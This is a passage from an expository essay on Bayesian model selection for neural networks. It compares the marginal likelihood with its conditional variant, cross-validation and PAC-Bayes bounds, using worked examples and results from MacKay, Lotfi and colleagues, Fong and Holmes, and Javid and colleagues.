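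½ × 40 × ln 50 − ½ × 20 × (ln 0.01 + ln 100) = 78 nats

The fitted weights hardly move, because the data determine them under either prior.

MacKay fixed this by using three variances, one for the weights from the inputs, one for the biases of the hidden units and one for everything feeding the outputs. The evidence rose, the predictions improved, and the two agreed more closely, which is the good correlation MacKay reported for models "well matched to a problem". The result is slightly less impressive because MacKay had found the fault by looking at the test error.

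Thodberg, in *Bayesian Backprop in Action*, applied the method to measuring the fat in minced pork from the light that passes through it. The networks had between one and eight hidden units and three separate prior variances, and those with high evidence had low test errors. Averaging the predictions of twelve networks with high evidence gave an error 6% below that of the individual networks and 21% below that of a network trained with early stopping. Pruning connections from the larger networks slightly reduced both the evidence and the accuracy of the predictions.

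### Five reasons for a mismatch

In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay also compared the evidence with test error for the splines fitted to the spiky data. The two gave similar rankings, but MacKay warned against relying on this and listed five reasons why they can differ:

1. Test error is noisy. Even with 90 test points, more than twice the 37 used for training, chance alone changes a mean squared error by about 15%.
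2. The evidence only makes some models more probable than others. A lead of one nat means odds of less than 3 to 1, so the model with lower evidence will often be the better one.
3. Two models can end up with identical predictions and different evidence, because one of them was more flexible beforehand and has a smaller Occam factor.
4. Test error usually describes a single network, at the most probable weights, while the evidence describes the whole posterior.
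5. All the models may be poor, for example because their prior doesn't suit the problem.

MacKay found the last of these the most interesting. If a bad prior makes the evidence and the test error disagree, switching to test error hides the problem, whereas investigating the disagreement may lead to a better prior. Adapting a remark by Jaynes, MacKay calls such a failure "an opportunity to learn". MacKay's example is a method for sharpening blurred images. For years nobody chose its equivalent of *a* by maximising the evidence. When researchers did, the images were bad, which showed that the prior was bad, and the search for a replacement produced much better results.

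Lotfi and colleagues think this advice is risky because someone who keeps inventing priors until the evidence is high may overfit the evidence, as in the earlier example of a prior centred on trained weights. Lotfi and colleagues also disagree with MacKay about how much a better prior can fix.

### Paying for the first predictions

Lotfi and colleagues (2022) argue that the evidence does not measure how well a network predicts after training. Because it includes predictions made before the model has seen much data, it can be low for a vague prior that contracts quickly to a posterior that predicts very well.

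The one-weight model illustrates this. Each observation is w plus noise of variance 1, and the true w is 0.5. Model A fixes w at 0. Model B gives w a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. We can measure each model's loss relative to that of a forecaster who knows the true w.

Model A loses an average of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 nats on every observation. Model B loses 4.11 nats on the first observation, because its prediction is spread over hundreds of units, and an average of ½ ln(i/(i − 1)) nats on each later observation i. After n observations, the total loss is on average 0.125n nats for A and 4.11 + ½ ln n nats for B.

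| Observations n | A's total loss | B's total loss | A's loss on the next observation | B's loss on the next observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 4.11 | 0.125 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 4.91 | 0.125 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 2.50 | 5.60 | 0.125 | 0.024 |
| 49 | 6.13 | 6.05 | 0.125 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 12.50 | 6.41 | 0.125 | 0.005 |

A lower total loss means higher evidence. After four observations, B is the better predictor of the next one, but on average its evidence stays below A's until there are 49. With 20 observations, choosing by evidence would usually select A, whose expected loss on the next observation is five times B's.

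*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) connects Bayesian model selection with how fast a model learns, and estimates the evidence from losses recorded during gradient descent. Lotfi and colleagues object to an earlier statement of this idea, that models which train faster have higher evidence. That claim would be true if all models predicted the first data point equally well. In the example above, model B learns quickly and model A doesn't learn at all, yet A has the higher evidence for a long time.

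As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues drop the early terms. Their conditional marginal likelihood is

ln p(D_m, …, D_n | D_1, …, D_(m−1)) = Σ ln p(D_i | D_1, …, D_(i−1))

with the sum running from i = m to n instead of from 1. This amounts to using the posterior from the first m − 1 points as a new prior and computing the ordinary evidence on the rest. Its value depends on which points come first, so they recommend averaging over several random orders. In the example with 20 observations, leaving out the first ten gives an average loss of 1.25 nats for A and 0.35 for B, which is the right order.

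### Fourier models and image classifiers

In their clearest experiment, Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sines and cosines with nine frequencies and fitted two models, one with nine frequencies and one with three. Both models gave every coefficient a prior standard deviation of 1. The log evidence was 28.9 for the nine-frequency model and 53.8 for the three-frequency model, although the larger model fitted the true curve much better. The larger model predicted new points better from about 50 observations onwards, but had lower evidence until there were 297.

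They report that the conditional version, computed after the first 85 points, reversed the order, with 28.9 for nine frequencies and 11.45 for three. The 28.9 can't be right. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, no prediction can score more than 1.38 nats per point, so the maximum for the remaining 15 points is 21, and the true function would score about 13 on average. The value is probably a copy of the full evidence. The larger model predicted well, so it is probably still ahead, but by about two nats rather than 17.

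They had drawn the true coefficients with standard deviations that fall as the inverse square of the frequency. When they gave the nine-frequency model a prior with the same pattern, it had the highest evidence of the three models. It predicted about as well as the three-frequency model when data were scarce, and matched the original nine-frequency model when data were plentiful. MacKay would presumably have called this a success, because the low evidence of the original nine-frequency model correctly indicated that its prior allowed far too much high-frequency variation. But someone using the evidence to choose between only the first two models would still have chosen the worse one.

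They trained 25 convolutional and residual networks of different widths and depths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, following the setup of Immer and colleagues, and compared the ranking by marginal likelihood with the ranking by test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the correlation was positive when the prior precision a was 100, and became increasingly negative as they lowered a to 0.1 and 0.001. Test accuracy hardly changed with a.

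This shows that a prior can look reasonable and still give an unreliable ranking. It is weaker evidence against the marginal likelihood itself, because the values were Laplace estimates, which are least reliable when the prior is wide. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most of their other experiments use the exact marginal likelihood and show similar failures.

When they chose a by maximising the evidence during training, the correlation became positive. It was stronger with a separate precision for each layer than with one for the whole network. With a single precision, it was still negative among the convolutional networks and turned positive only when they included the residual ones. MacKay found much the same pattern with the robot arm thirty years earlier. Lotfi and colleagues conclude, however, that the theory gives no reason to think one variance per layer is the right amount of freedom.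 The correlation breaks down with too few or too many adjustable variances, and a user without test data can't tell when the number is right.

The conditional version correlated positively with accuracy at every prior precision they tried. To compute it, they trained each network on 80% of the training data, used 5% to adjust the width of the Laplace posterior, and scored 20 sampled networks on the remaining 15%. As they note, this is very close to ordinary validation on held-out data, and the validation loss of the averaged predictions correlated with test accuracy about as well. The validation loss of the single most probable network correlated less well. For image classifiers, then, their results mainly support holding out data and averaging the predictions before scoring them.

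The two scores differ in whether they average over networks before or after multiplying over data points. Suppose two sampled networks classify two held-out photographs. One network gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The first score averages the networks' probabilities for each photograph, which gives 0.5 for both, and then multiplies these averages to get 0.25. The conditional marginal likelihood multiplies each network's probabilities first and then averages the products, which gives 0.09.

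The average of 20 products can't exceed the largest of them or be less than a twentieth of it. Its logarithm is therefore within 3 nats of the score of the sampled network that does best on the held-out data, which is a trivial difference on a large held-out set, where the total runs to thousands of nats. Computed this way, the conditional marginal likelihood barely reflects any benefit from averaging the networks' predictions. This may be partly why it ranked the largest convolutional networks badly. They were accurate but overconfident, and the ranking improved once Lotfi and colleagues had corrected their confidence.

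### Tuning the prior with thousands of adjustable numbers

A Gaussian process needs a kernel, which specifies how strongly the process's values at two inputs are correlated. In deep kernel learning, a neural network first transforms the inputs, and researchers usually train all its weights by maximising the evidence. The "prior" then has thousands of adjustable parameters, and the evidence is exact. Lotfi and colleagues maximised the conditional evidence instead. On standard regression problems with 100 to 700 training points, this lowered the test error when data were scarce, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew.

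They also trained models on one task and tested them on a related one. In one pair of experiments, the models estimated the angle of a face in photographs of people who were not in the training data. In the others, models trained on handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset classified characters from another dataset, EMNIST.

| Task and kernel | Trained on evidence | Trained on conditional evidence |
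|---|---|---|
| Face angle, squared error, RBF | 0.12 | 0.066 |
| Face angle, squared error, spectral | 0.10 | 0.076 |
| Handwriting, accuracy, cosine | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| Handwriting, accuracy, normalised cosine | 75.1% | 76.0% |
| Handwriting, accuracy, linear | 76.0% | 75.6% |

The conditional version was slightly worse with the linear kernel, although they describe it as consistently better. The uncertainties are also large. For the face angles with the RBF kernel, the quoted margin of ±0.08 is larger than the difference between the two methods.

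Neither version prevents overfitting. In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 50 units as the mean of a Gaussian process and trained it by maximising the evidence on 50 points. The model fitted the training points but made confident, wrong predictions beyond them. The volume term doesn't include the mean, so nothing penalised the network's flexibility. Maximising the evidence can also lead to underfitting. When they repeatedly generated data from a Gaussian process and used the evidence to estimate how quickly its functions varied, the estimates were too smooth on average, mostly when there were fewer than 20 points. The conditional version had almost the same bias.

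PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected test loss of a random draw from the posterior, gives a rough idea of how many numbers one can safely tune. Lotfi and colleagues discuss a bound of this type, due to Germain and others, that falls as the evidence rises. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and 2 nats and the log evidence is −0.2 nats per example, then with plenty of data the expected test loss is almost certainly below about 0.42 nats. The bound assumes the model was fixed before seeing the data. Comparing k models loosens it as much as lowering the total log evidence by ln k nats, which is only 4.6 nats for a hundred networks.

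They conclude that tuning a continuous setting by gradient descent forfeits any guarantee, since it searches infinitely many models. Formally that's correct, but one could restrict each setting to a hundred values chosen in advance, which would add 4.6 nats per setting to the bound. For the roughly 400 prior precisions that Immer and colleagues tuned, this adds 1,842 nats, or 0.04 per image with 50,000 images. For 3,000 kernel weights tuned on 700 data points, it adds about 20 nats per point, which makes the bound useless. The number of tuned settings relative to the amount of data therefore matters much more than whether they are continuous.

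### The evidence as cross-validation

Cross-validation, the usual alternative to the evidence, hides some of the data, fits the model to the rest and scores its predictions of the hidden part. Fong and Holmes, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the evidence is itself a form of cross-validation. It equals the score from hiding every possible subset of the data, of every size, when the score is the log probability that the posterior gives to the hidden points.

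The proof starts from the product of one-step predictions, whose logarithm is a sum of n scores. This sum is the same for any order of the data, so we can average it over all orders. The last term then becomes the average score for predicting one point from the other n − 1, which is leave-one-out cross-validation. The term before it is the average score for predicting one point from n − 2 others, and so on down to the first term, which is the average score for predicting a point from the prior alone. All n terms count equally, so on average the evidence measures how well the model predicts after seeing about half the data.

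A model's performance after training on half the data is an imperfect guide to its performance after training on all of it. The conditional marginal likelihood scores only predictions made after the model has seen more of the data, so it scores fewer points. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each point from all the others and so scores every point, but it requires n posteriors instead of one.

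Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, points out that dropping the early terms only shifts the problem. A model can score badly because of prior–data conflict, where the prior makes the observed data improbable, or because of misspecification, where no setting of the weights gives the true distribution. Only the effect of prior–data conflict fades as data accumulate. When one model has worse conflict but milder misspecification than another, the conditional marginal likelihood and measures based on training speed can also favour the model that generalises worse. Kirsch adds that the "low-data" regime can still include large datasets.

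For example, suppose model C always loses 0.08 nats per point, and model D, which can represent the truth, loses about 10/i nats on the point after the first i. D predicts better once it has seen more than 125 points. With 150 points, of which the first 75 are dropped, the remaining loss is 6.0 nats for C and 6.9 for D, so the conditional version still favours C. Dropping the first 120 gives 2.4 for C and 2.2 for D, which ranks them correctly but by a negligible margin. The best cut-off depends on the learning curves being compared. In their regression experiments, Lotfi and colleagues found that performance generally improved as they conditioned on a larger share of the data. A longer review, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, likewise questions how useful the conditional version is in deep learning.

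The link with cross-validation also weakens another objection, from Lotfi and colleagues, that the evidence has little to do with averaged predictions. They use the split into average fit minus divergence, in which the fit is that of individual networks drawn from the posterior. They argue that if several peaks of the posterior give usefully different functions, averaging over them improves the predictions but not the evidence. Yet every term in the product of one-step predictions is an averaged prediction, so any improvement in those averages raises the evidence. Both decompositions are exact, and in the one Lotfi and colleagues use, the benefit of combining different functions appears in the divergence instead of the fit. The remaining objection is that averaging may help only late in the sequence, when few terms are left for it to improve.

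### Small networks without the Laplace approximation

In *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020), Javid, Handley and colleagues repeated MacKay's comparison using nested sampling, which doesn't assume that the posterior is Gaussian or has a single peak. They studied 49 combinations of architecture, activation function and prior, with between 14 and 156 adjustable parameters. They used 506 records of Boston house prices, each with 13 inputs, and randomly split them into equal training and test sets ten times. The largest models took up to 12 hours to run.

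Models with higher evidence generally had lower test error. Among models with fixed prior and noise variances, ReLU networks had higher evidence than tanh networks and also predicted better. Models that inferred these variances from the data had higher evidence and lower test error than those that fixed them. The correlation between evidence and test error was stronger with separate prior variances for each layer than with one for the whole network, which again agrees with the robot arm results. Giving each input to a layer its own variance made the prior more flexible, but these networks predicted worse than those with layer-wise variances.

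Javid and colleagues also averaged the networks, weighting each by its evidence. The best such average had a test error of 0.1732, about 3% lower than the best single model's 0.1791.

This is the best support for MacKay's position, because errors of the Laplace estimate can't explain it, but all the results come from one small data set. The models with fixed variances also assumed a noise variance of 1, as large as the total variance of the standardised prices. If the squared error on the training data was about 0.15, that mistake alone lowered their log evidence by around 130 nats, so we can learn little about networks from the gap in evidence between the fixed and inferred models. Javid and colleagues also averaged the evidence over the ten splits before taking its logarithm. A difference of five nats in log evidence is a factor of 148 in evidence, so the split with the highest evidence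 can dominate that average, while the test error weights all ten splits equally.

The networks were also tiny, and every training set had more data points than the model had parameters. The study shows that the evidence can be a good guide to generalisation in roughly the conditions MacKay worked in. It doesn't settle whether the exact evidence would also be a good guide for an image classifier, where nobody can compute it.

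### Testing hypotheses, tuning priors and choosing networks

Much of the disagreement comes from using "model selection" for three different tasks. The first is hypothesis testing, where the aim is to find which of several fixed models produced the data. The second is tuning a prior by adjusting a few numbers, such as a, within a model. The third is choosing the trained network that best predicts new data, regardless of how it makes those predictions.

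For testing hypotheses, the marginal likelihood is the right quantity by definition, and Lotfi and colleagues agree. It should be sensitive to the prior here, since the prior is part of the hypothesis. The conditional marginal likelihood would be a poor substitute. The table gives the share of data sets, each with 20 observations, for which each criterion selects the flexible model B over model A, which fixes w at zero. The conditional marginal likelihood leaves out the terms for the first ten observations.

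| True w | Better predictor | Evidence selects B | Conditional evidence selects B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | 10% | 69% |
| 0 | A | 0.05% | 21% |

When w is zero, A is the true hypothesis, and the evidence almost never rejects it. The conditional version, with half the data left out, rejects it in about a fifth of data sets however many observations there are, whereas the error rate of the evidence goes to zero as observations are added. The mistake barely harms prediction, because B's estimate of w soon gets close to zero. Physicists who compare cosmological models, as Hergt and colleagues did in 2026, want to know which hypothesis is true, so they have good reason to use the evidence.

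In neural networks, the marginal likelihood has the best record when used to tune priors. The main example is the image classifiers of Immer and colleagues. Results on the robot arm and house price data both suggest that one prior variance per layer is a sensible starting point. The method becomes unreliable when there are enough tuned hyperparameters to fit the data themselves.

The case for using the marginal likelihood to choose a trained network is weak wherever data are plentiful. Holding out 15% of 50,000 photographs gives 7,500 for validation, enough to measure an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points, and requires no prior or Hessian. The estimated marginal likelihood can also change for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as the rescaling of weights that Pal and Rai studied.

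A rule to prefer the simpler network does not help either. Fortuin (2026), in slides for a workshop on Bayesian model choice, argues that simplicity has no practical universal definition and always depends on a prior belief or a choice of representation. Two people with different priors can therefore rank the same two networks differently even if both calculate correctly.

The evidence is most useful for choosing a network when there is too little data to set any aside. With MacKay's 37 training points, a 15% test set would contain five or six points, so the score would be mostly noise. Even then, repeating the comparison under a few plausible priors is worthwhile. If the ranking changes, the evidence mostly reflects the choice of prior, and cross-validation is safer.
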